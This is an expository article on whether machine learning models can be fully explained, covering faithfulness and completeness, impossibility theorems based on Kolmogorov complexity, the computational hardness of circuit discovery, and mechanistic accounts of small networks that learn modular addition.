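# Can complex machine learning models be fully explained, and what are partial explanations worth?

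## What a perfect explanation of a model would be

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Nobody writes its rules by hand; a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers step by step until the function's outputs suit the data. Most prominent models are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of small calculations. They are now used to write text, score loan applicants and analyze medical scans. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, try to explain in understandable terms how such models produce their outputs. They have not settled whether anyone can explain a large model completely, or what a partial explanation is worth.

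Complex models are hard to explain even with full access to them. Anyone who holds a copy of a network can inspect every number in it, run it on any input and get the same result each time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" because its practitioners have exact observations and a full formal description of the object they study, yet still do not understand it.

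### A network with four weights

A very small network shows where the difficulty comes from. It takes one number, x, and returns one number, y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x)
h₂ = max(0, −0.5x)
y = 0.5h₁ + 2h₂

The numbers 2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The units h₁ and h₂ are neurons. Each multiplies its input by a weight and, in this network, replaces any negative result with zero. A neuron's activation is its value for a particular input. The two neurons form a layer between the input and the output. Large networks stack many layers, with thousands of neurons in each.

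For an input of 3, the activations are 6 and 0, and the output is 3. For an input of −4, they are 0 and 2, and the output is 4. A few more trials make it clear that the network returns the absolute value of its input, which is the input's distance from zero. The four weights determine this behaviour exactly, but few readers would recognise it from the list "2, −0.5, 0.5, 2". The list also contains detail that makes no difference, since doubling the first weight and halving the third would leave every output unchanged.

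The second neuron in the example is active only when the input is negative, so it represents a feature, a property of the input that the model encodes internally. The path from the input through that neuron to the output is a circuit, a connected set of parts that carries out an identifiable computation. In larger networks, features often don't correspond to individual neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap.

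Some readers can use a network's weights. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the language model Astra passed 1,218 instances of tasks on small networks. On 570 of them it never ran the network and used only the weights, the task statement and mathematics. One task involved a network of about 20 units containing six counters, and Astra had to find how many steps pass before each output repeats. That number can exceed ten trillion, and a permitted run showed only 1,024 steps, but Astra solved all 20 versions from the weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, also from 2026, reports more mixed results. A language model reading a satellite-image network found a green feature and connected it to the correct output, but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees. The model had assumed that the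 network sorted photographs of animals, and nothing in the arithmetic showed otherwise. Weights determine what a network computes, but a reader needs outside knowledge to say what the computation is about.

### Faithful, complete and legible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, rather than just sounding plausible. It is complete if it accounts for the model's behaviour on every input in a stated range. It is legible if it is short and simple enough for a person to follow and check. It is easy to produce an explanation that has any two of these properties but lacks the third.

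A model's raw weights, with the rule for combining them, are a faithful and complete account of it, but nobody can read them when there are millions. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that such a list is still an explanation. Its example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. The classification follows logically from the network's weights, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the most probable class is chosen, much as a prediction follows from a law of nature and some observations. Adding weights makes the deduction longer but no less valid. On this account, complexity makes the explanation harder to understand, and understanding depends on the reader as well as on the explanation. Some philosophers reply that an explanation fails if nobody understands it. The dispute is partly about what "explanation"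 means, and it doesn't solve the practical problem that the list is unreadable.

A one-line summary can be legible and cover every input but still be false. For example, "the network squares its input" is false of the four-weight network, which computes the absolute value. Testing only −1, 0 and 1 would miss the error, because the two functions agree at those inputs.

A correct explanation of the model's output for a single input is incomplete. For an input of −4, the first neuron is inactive, the second has an activation of 2, and the last weight doubles this to 4. Anyone can verify this, but it doesn't explain the output for an input of 3.

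A perfect explanation is faithful, complete and legible. The four-weight network can be explained perfectly. It returns the distance of its input from zero by sending positive inputs through one neuron and negative inputs through the other, and each final weight undoes the scaling that came before. A partial explanation gives up some faithfulness or completeness to stay legible.

Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger form. Suppose someone explains the same network by saying that it squares its input and then takes the positive square root. This explanation gives the right outputs but gets every step wrong. For an input of −4, its intermediate value is 16, while the network's activations are 0 and 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. An explanation has what they call explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations,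 layer by layer. Mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it, aims at the stronger form. The difference matters most for untested inputs. An explanation that fits a thousand tested outputs may fail on the next, but a correct account of the mechanism gives a reason to expect that it will hold.

We can't test either form of explanation by how convincing it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. They add that usefulness is not a test either. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each output of a text model, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it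 is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them not to trust the output, even though none of the highlights have anything to do with how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg also call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" that will probably never be found. They argue that an interpretation approximates the model and so loses information, which means it must be wrong for some inputs. This argument does not apply to the four-weight network, because one sentence describes all its outputs. Whether it applies to a large network depends on how far the network's behaviour can be compressed. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, liken interpretability to a model's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length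 of the shortest program that produces a given object. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness by model, task or region of the input space, and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation covers all the inputs in question, and a local one covers only some of them, often just one. Erasmus and colleagues define the distinction by comparison, so one explanation is local relative to another if it explains a subset of what the other explains. They also use the example of a network that computes absolute values. For positive inputs, the network returns what it receives, so "y = x" is a faithful local explanation but a bad global one.

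Explanations also differ in whether they are built into a model or produced after training. Designers can make a model readable by keeping it to a simple form, such as a short decision tree, which reaches its output through a few yes-or-no questions. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of built-in readability need evidence like any other claim. Some researchers had treated attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of a text, as inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on this. In Sharkey and colleagues' account of the field's history, early work favoured models that were readable by design. As networks grew, many researchers turned to explaining individual decisions, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability then studied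 the broader question of how a network solves a whole class of problems.

Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into a new one that is easier to understand. A total interpretation changes the facts cited, the reasoning, and the description of what needs explaining. One example is replacing an unfamiliar variable throughout with "radiologically white tissue". A partial interpretation keeps the thing to be explained but explains it another way, for instance with a shorter derivation of the same output. An interpretation that is partial in this sense may leave nothing out.

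Their other division concerns how the new explanation relates to the old. An approximative interpretation replaces the model f with a simpler function g that has similar outputs. One can measure the gap by adding up the squared differences, ∫(f(x) − g(x))² dx. For the absolute value function between −1 and 1, the best straight line by this measure is the flat line y = ½. Its total squared error is 1/6, and at zero it is off by ½. On positive inputs alone, the line y = x has no error. This is why methods that explain a complicated model with straight lines usually do so one small region at a time.

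An isomorphic interpretation keeps the structure and changes the language, as in the rule for absolute value, "if x is negative, drop the minus sign; otherwise leave it alone". For large networks, the two types of interpretation overlap. A decision tree can approximate a network to any desired accuracy, but for useful networks the trees tend to become so large that they are unreadable too.

### What people want an explanation for

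Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, surveyed what researchers meant by "interpretability" and found several distinct ideas. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model. Others wanted to discover causes in the world, to know whether a model would still work in new conditions, to give a human decision-maker more information, or to check that decisions were fair. One explanation may not serve all of these purposes. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. The prediction was sound for past patients, but using it to decide who needed urgent care could have been deadly. An explanation that exposed this one rule would have been valuable even if it explained nothing else about the model.

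The properties that people think make a model interpretable vary as much as their aims. The strictest one Lipton describes is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A deep decision tree or a linear formula with thousands of terms fails this test, and a compact neural network can pass it. A looser definition requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning.

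Trust needs the most care of these aims, because an explanation can increase users' trust in a system whether or not the system deserves it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted when it results from the system's trustworthiness, meaning its ability to keep a stated commitment such as accuracy or equal treatment. The paper proposes checking this by measuring users' trust, making the model worse, and measuring trust again. Trust that came from an attractive interface will not change. In practice, warranted trust means reliance that matches the evidence of how well the system works. That evidence can come from an explanation of the system's reasoning or from its record, including test results, just as patients may trust a doctor who cites good studies or one with a long history of correct diagnoses.

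An explanation can reassure people without helping them understand the model. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews experiments with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but have no real content. In some of them, the empty text increased people's agreement with an AI or their trust in it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems; half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. When an argument for each answer was added, acceptance rose to 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With arguments both for and against, it was 67.7% and 46.9%.

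One-sided explanations increased acceptance of right answers far more than acceptance of wrong ones in a study by Palod and colleagues. The researchers conclude that these explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but with 25 people in each group, the four-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance. More tellingly, participants rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of responses), although a second model had written those arguments afterwards. The two-sided version scored lower (72.4%) but led to slightly more accurate judgements.

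Two questions help to judge any claim to have explained a model. The first is whether the explanation covers one output, a range of inputs or the whole network, and whether it describes behaviour or mechanism. The second is how much it leaves unexplained, which can be answered only if someone stated the range in advance.

*Computation, not weight access* (2026) shows one way to check whether an explanation is faithful. A language model receives a network that predicts death within a month of a type of brain haemorrhage. It must explain what the network computes and write a simple model that imitates it. The test compares the imitation's predictions with the network's own, so it checks the network's behaviour but not its mechanism.

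The last question is what the explanation lets people do. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

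## A proof that no short explanation can be fully faithful on complex tasks

The four-weight network has a perfect explanation, but a large model may not. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) proved that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is sufficiently complex, the model performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call this a quadrilemma. It applies to explanations of any form, including prose, formulas and computer programs, whereas earlier impossibility results covered particular methods, such as those that score the importance of each input feature.

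### The four conditions

Suzuki and Wang measure the complexity of a task with conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y|x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the true answer y when given the question x. A long answer can have a low complexity if a short program produces it, such as one that prints "01" a million times or prints the question backwards. An answer with no pattern has a complexity close to its own length, as most strings do. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The complexity of the whole task is the average of C(y|x) over the questions and answers that occur.

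The theorem measures performance by the logarithm of perplexity, a standard score for language models. A language model assigns a probability Q(y|x) to each possible answer y to a question x. Its perplexity on that question is 1 divided by the probability it gave the true answer, so the logarithm is −log Q(y|x), with y the true answer. In base 2, the score is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was one half, and 10 bits if it was 1/1,024. Lower scores are better.

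In this proof, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, called the interpreter, can use it to compute the probability of every possible answer to any precision. A unique label such as "model 7" does not qualify, because nobody can work out the model's answers from it. The condition concerns only the model's outputs, but it also covers the internal steps if we count activations as part of the output.

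Researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of interpretability. Suzuki and Wang avoid the problem by using length instead. They think every interpretable explanation must be short, so if no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either. They support this with figures on human reading and memory. A person reading English nonfiction at 238 words a minute, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even when each parameter is rounded to 4 bits, so reading it would take about seven years. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

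### The inequality

Take a question x, its true answer y, and a completely faithful explanation e of how the model responds to x. Suzuki and Wang proved that

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits any character needs (7 for ASCII, the basic English character set), so L|e| is the explanation's length in bits. The constant c does not depend on the model or the question.

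The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer. The interpreter uses the explanation to compute the probability of every possible answer, then divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per answer, each as wide as that answer's probability. Narrower segments take more digits to point to. A segment of width 1/1,024 takes about ten binary digits, which is the model's log perplexity on that answer. The explanation and these digits are enough to reproduce the answer y, and no program that outputs y can be shorter than C(y|x). The term 2 log(L|e| + 1) counts the extra digits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the answer's digits begin. The constant c accounts for the interpreter and other fixed parts of the program.

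Suppose the true answer consists of 1,000 patternless bits and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. Ignoring c, L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) must be at least 990. An explanation of about 970 bits satisfies this, since the logarithmic term adds about 20. In ASCII, that is at least 139 characters. The answer itself would take 143 characters, so the explanation has to be almost as long as the answer, but it is still short enough to read.

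Including c removes even this requirement. In the published proof, c is a negative number whose size is more than three times the length of the interpreter program, so an interpreter of 1,000 bits would bring the right-hand side below zero.

The inequality also allows a short explanation when the answers are random. If the true answer is a record of 1,000 coin flips, the best model gives every sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and has a log perplexity of 1,000 bits. That makes the left-hand side large enough without any explanation, and the sentence "all sequences are equally likely" describes the model. Long explanations become necessary when a model reliably predicts answers that no short program can produce. Suzuki and Wang prove that tasks with such answers exist by giving an extreme example, a single question whose only answer is a long patternless string.

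### A million unrelated facts

The limit becomes serious when a model can answer many unrelated questions, which we can show by extending the theorem from one question to a list. For example, a model might have learned a million facts, each a patternless 20-bit answer to its own question, and give every correct answer a probability of 1. Each answer alone has a complexity of only about 20 bits, so the theorem requires almost nothing of an explanation for one question, and averaging over the questions does not change that. But an explanation of the whole model must cover all the answers at once.

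We can apply the inequality by treating the list of questions as one long question and the list of answers as one answer of 20 million bits. The log perplexity is 0, so the explanation must be about 20 million bits long. Subtracting a few thousand bits for the interpreter barely changes the result.

At 7 bits per character, this is about 2.9 million characters. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, a person could read it in about 44 hours, but it is more than 80 times as long as the record for memorised digits. A version in ordinary sentences would be longer, because English is repetitive and carries less information per character.

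The reader can supply some of the information. "The model names the capital of every country correctly" is short, and it is a complete and faithful explanation for someone who owns an atlas. The theorem still holds, because the atlas is part of the interpreter and its length is included in c. The theorem applies to the combined length of the explanation and the reader's background knowledge, so people may be able to describe much of a large model's behaviour briefly by referring to things they already know.

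The complexity of real language tasks is harder to determine. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Suzuki and Wang see little hope of computing their average in practice. They hypothesize that no short program will match large models, because text generation was poor until large models arrived. This evidence is indirect, since a short program may exist that programmers have not found. Stored facts provide a firmer argument. A model that correctly answers questions about many unrelated names and dates must contain at least as much information as those names and dates, and so must any explanation that lets a reader who does not know them predict the model's answers.

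### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only exact explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave approximate ones to future work. How much allowing a small error shortens an explanation depends on the behaviour, and for the million unrelated facts it shortens it very little. If an explanation gives the wrong answer to 1% of the questions, a list of corrections could repair it, using about 81,000 bits to identify the 10,000 wrong answers and 200,000 bits to replace them. The explanation and the corrections must still add up to 20 million bits, so the explanation alone needs about 19.7 million.

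A model might follow one simple rule for 99% of the million questions and have memorised patternless answers to the others. A complete explanation would need about 281,000 bits to list the exceptions, but the rule alone might fit in a sentence and would be right 99% of the time.

Suzuki and Wang describe an extreme case of this effect. They start with a simple probability distribution over answers and move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another that takes a very long program to describe. The new distribution can be as complex as one likes, yet the simple one predicts almost equally well. For this reason, they reject the more obvious measure for their theorem, the complexity of the true distribution. The example also shows that removing a negligible error from an explanation can make it far longer.

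Another option is to explain only one property of a model, but exactly. "Changing the applicant's name never changes the decision" could be true of every input to a credit model, even if nobody could write down all the model's decisions. The theorem does not exclude such statements, because they do not let anyone compute the model's full output. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application. However, the property someone cares about may not have a short, accurate description. For example, whether a model ever gives dangerous advice might depend on thousands of unrelated details.

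The theorem's treatment of interpretability as shortness is also open to question, because a long text can be easy to use even if it has no short equivalent. Anyone can look up a number in a telephone directory, for example, because the entries are in alphabetical order and do not depend on one another. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation might be easy to follow if it is regular. They answer that a regular explanation always has a short equivalent, such as the one-line program that prints "01" a million times, but this does not apply to the directory. An explanation of the million facts could be arranged like a directory, so that any reader could check a particular answer in under a minute without knowing the whole explanation.

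A large network would be harder to document in this way if its parts interacted so much that each entry referred to hundreds of others. The theorem does not establish how far researchers can separate a real network into independent parts. Developers can also still deploy a simpler model that performs less well but may have a complete explanation that people can read.

### Explanations as complex as the model

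Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, reached a related limit by a shorter argument. Rao treats the model and its explanation as two functions, f and g, and measures each by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If g gives the same output as f for every input, they are the same function and so have the same complexity. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for at least one input.

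Complexity in this sense is different from size. A network with a billion weights that computes the absolute value of its input has the same Kolmogorov complexity as the four-weight network. Rao's theorem therefore doesn't show whether a particular model has a short explanation. Suzuki and Wang's result connects the length of the explanation to the difficulty of the task, which gives a reason to expect that many good models have no short explanation.

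Rao's argument works for worst-case error, which is the largest error on any possible input. Rao also applies it to expected error, the average over inputs that occur in practice, but it fails there. Consider a model that takes 20-bit inputs and returns one bit. Only inputs that begin with 0 ever occur, and for these the model returns the last bit of the input. For inputs that begin with 1, its outputs have no pattern. A full description of the model needs about 524,000 bits, one for each unused input, but the short explanation "the model returns the last bit" has an expected error of zero.

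The proof mishandles inputs that never occur. Rao assumes that correcting the simple function on those inputs would give a description of the model shorter than the shortest possible one, which would be a contradiction. In this example the corrections alone take 524,000 bits, so there is no contradiction. Similar cases arise when every input can occur. If the patternless half of the inputs came up once in a billion uses, the short explanation's expected error would be above zero but at most one in a billion.

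Rao argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error all at once. The proof relies on worst-case error. For a model that answers yes or no, an explanation that is wrong on one input out of trillions has the largest possible worst-case error. The argument therefore doesn't show that the three goals conflict for a regulator who would accept an explanation that is wrong once in a million uses.

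Rao's theorem about random functions also needs correcting. According to the theorem, if a table assigns a random yes or no to every input, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table must be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could copy 60% of the table and answer "no" everywhere else. About half of those guesses would be wrong, for a total error of about 20%. For large tables, the calculation in the proof does support the weaker claim that an explanation less than about 18% as long as the table will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. Some functions therefore don't have even a good approximate explanation that is much shorter than their tables.

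Rao is more optimistic about explanations for limited ranges of inputs. If a model's output changes gradually, one can approximate it by dividing the input space into small cells and recording one value for each. With ten divisions along each dimension, inputs with 1,000 dimensions need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. Real data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. If that surface has ten, about 10¹⁰ (ten billion) cells are enough. That is still too many to read, but functions often have much shorter descriptions than a table of cells. For example, a function that adds 1,000 numbers has 1,000 input dimensions but can be described in one line.

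Rao also proposes that any requirement to explain a model should depend on the explanation's purpose. Each requirement would specify the relevant inputs, the largest acceptable error, the permitted form of explanation and a limit on complexity. One could then check whether an explanation meets the requirement, which is not possible when a rule demands "full explainability".

### The cost of finding an explanation

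A short and accurate explanation can exist even if no one can find it. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

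In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of most language models. One version of the problem is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that on its own gives the same output as the whole network for a single input. Finding such a set is NP-hard, although checking a proposed one is easy because one only has to run it. Even a network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

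Many of the other searches they examined are also hard, and restricting them to shallow networks does not generally help. For many of these searches, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a result close to the best one. They also found that searching for a circuit that works for all inputs can be harder than searching for one that works for a few known inputs. They use this to explain why some circuits that seemed faithful in experiments matched the network only on the inputs tested.

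Less ambitious searches are tractable. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, though it may also contain unnecessary ones. One simple way to find such a circuit for a single input is to list the neurons in any order and remove them from the end. The full network produces the right output, so if the empty one does not, removing one more neuron must break the behaviour at some point. Repeatedly testing the midpoint between a working version and a broken one finds this point in about 20 tests for a network with a million neurons. The resulting circuit is correct for that input but may be much larger than necessary.

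Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, looked at ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. They considered five tasks that arise in explaining a single prediction:

- checking whether a given set of input features guarantees the prediction
- finding the smallest set that does
- finding the fewest features whose change would reverse the prediction
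- calculating how often the prediction survives when some features are fixed and the others vary
- computing Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features

For a single decision tree, four of the five tasks take polynomial time, but finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction is NP-hard. For ensembles with no limit on the number of trees, all five are hard, even if every tree is tiny.

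Linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, become hard to explain even sooner, when only two are combined. The proof for some of the tasks starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether any numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. For the list 3, 4, 5, 12, 34 and the target 9, the answer is yes, because 4 + 5 = 9. Suppose each input feature includes or excludes one number. One linear model outputs yes if the sum is at least 9, and the other outputs yes if it is at most 9, so both output yes only if the sum is exactly 9. Finding out whether some change to the inputs could make both models output yes therefore requires solving the subset-sum problem. That is easy for five small numbers, but no known method is fast for every long list of very large ones.

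The tasks are easier for small ensembles of trees, and four of the five again take polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. Each tree gives its prediction at an endpoint called a leaf. Inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree receive the same votes, so an algorithm can work through the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while ten such trees have 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore favour a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations are important. Their results concern how long an explanation takes to compute, and a person may still struggle to understand one that a computer produces quickly.

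The NP-hardness results are proven, but they rule out an efficient algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which remains an open question. Some of the finer results also depend on the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1]. For the tree ensembles, this conjecture implies that the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of trees. None of the results here assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Suzuki and Wang's theorem and Rao's result for worst-case error do not depend on any such conjecture.

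All these hardness results describe the worst case, and the networks that training produces might be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues defend the worst-case approach by arguing that researchers know little about which networks are easy to analyse. They also point to experiments in which practical search methods found conflicting or unfaithful circuits. Those failures are what one would expect if the problem is hard, but poor search methods could also have caused them.

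## Modular addition: a small network explained almost completely

People can explain some small networks despite the limits on explaining large models. The best-studied of these small networks does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 10 + 5 = 15, and 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

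In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. For 70 and 60, the right answer is 17, since 130 − 113 = 17. The network received the numbers as unrelated symbols, so the inputs did not indicate that 70 comes after 69. It had one layer of attention followed by one layer of 512 neurons.

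There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the researchers used 30% of them for training. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Since the network could now add pairs it hadn't been trained on, it must have learned more than a list of answers.

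### Addition by rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found places the numbers around a circle. On a clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. A full turn doesn't change a position on a circle, so adding the angles gives the remainder without any division.

The network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. Two trigonometric identities then give the coordinates of the sum of angles A and B:

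cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

In the clock example, the coordinates are about (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. The identities give (0, 1), the point at 90°.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer a score, cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of that answer. The right answer scores 1 because the difference is zero. On the clock, 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. A third identity turns this step into simple weighted addition:

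cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

With 113 positions, one circle would separate the answers poorly, since the two nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles and adds up the scores. On a circle of frequency k, moving from one number to the next means turning by k × 360/113 degrees. The five key frequencies in this network are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 52, consecutive numbers are 166° apart, but numbers that differ by 50 nearly coincide, because 52 × 50 is one more than a multiple of 113. An answer that is 50 too high scores 0.998 on that circle. On the other four it scores 0.34, −1.00, 0.63 and −0.86, for a total of about 0.11. The right answer scores 5. (These totals count the circles equally, whereas the network weights some more than others.)

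### Removing and keeping the key frequencies

The researchers first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as an input number increased. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation.

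A formula can fit a network's activations without describing anything the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss. This loss is the log perplexity from Suzuki and Wang's theorem, computed with natural logarithms. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024, while guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the parts that the explanation ignored were slightly harming the network's performance. The researchers had also found ten patterns in the neurons' combined activity, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and they ran a similar test on these. Keeping only the ten patterns halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. When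 they replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by just 3% and the accuracy did not change.

The explanation also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with the five frequencies alone at earlier stages of training. The mechanism had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a part of training that shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated such measures of hidden progress, but notes that they usually derive them from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues derived theirs this way, so they could not have used it to predict when the jump would come.

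### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm described above, which has to multiply coordinates, as attention can do. When they fixed the attention so that both inputs always had equal weight, the network still learned to add, but apparently by another method, which they called the "pizza".

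The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two input points. For 10 and 5 on a clock face, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 225°. For 1 and 2, it lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. Both pairs have the answer 3, and doubling either angle gives 90°, the position of 3. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify the line. It can do this using absolute values instead of multiplication. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values, as in the four-weight network.

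This method fails for inputs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have midpoints close to the centre and get weak scores. The pizza score is |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C), the clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

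Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. They reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that were opposite on one circle were usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

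### What the neurons compute

Both studies described what entered and left the layer of neurons in the middle of the network, but not how the layer turned one into the other. They had checked this step only by running the inputs through it, as if the layer were a lookup table. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained the layer in pizza networks as a form of numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles.

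Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own fixed angle φ. Let s be half the summed angle, (A + B)/2. Apart from the pizza factor, the neuron's activation is proportional to max(0, cos(s + φ)), and its effect on the score of an answer at angle C is proportional to that activation times cos(C + 2φ). If there were a neuron for every φ from −π to π, their total effect would be

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − C)

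Since 2s is A + B, this is the score that picks out the right answer. A real network has a limited number of neurons, each supplying one rectangle. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum of the rectangles differed from the true area by only 3% to 5%. The integral also explains an odd pattern in the weights, where a neuron's output angle was almost exactly twice its input angle.

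The fit was uneven. In 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, the main frequency was the same on both sides of every neuron. The scores of their main pizza network matched the clock formula better than the pizza formula because of weaker waves at twice each main frequency. These waves help most when the inputs are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weakest, so dismissing them as noise would have meant missing how the network corrects its errors.

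### Whether the algorithms are one family

More recent work suggests that the clock and the pizza are closely related. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine any number below 91, so if they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

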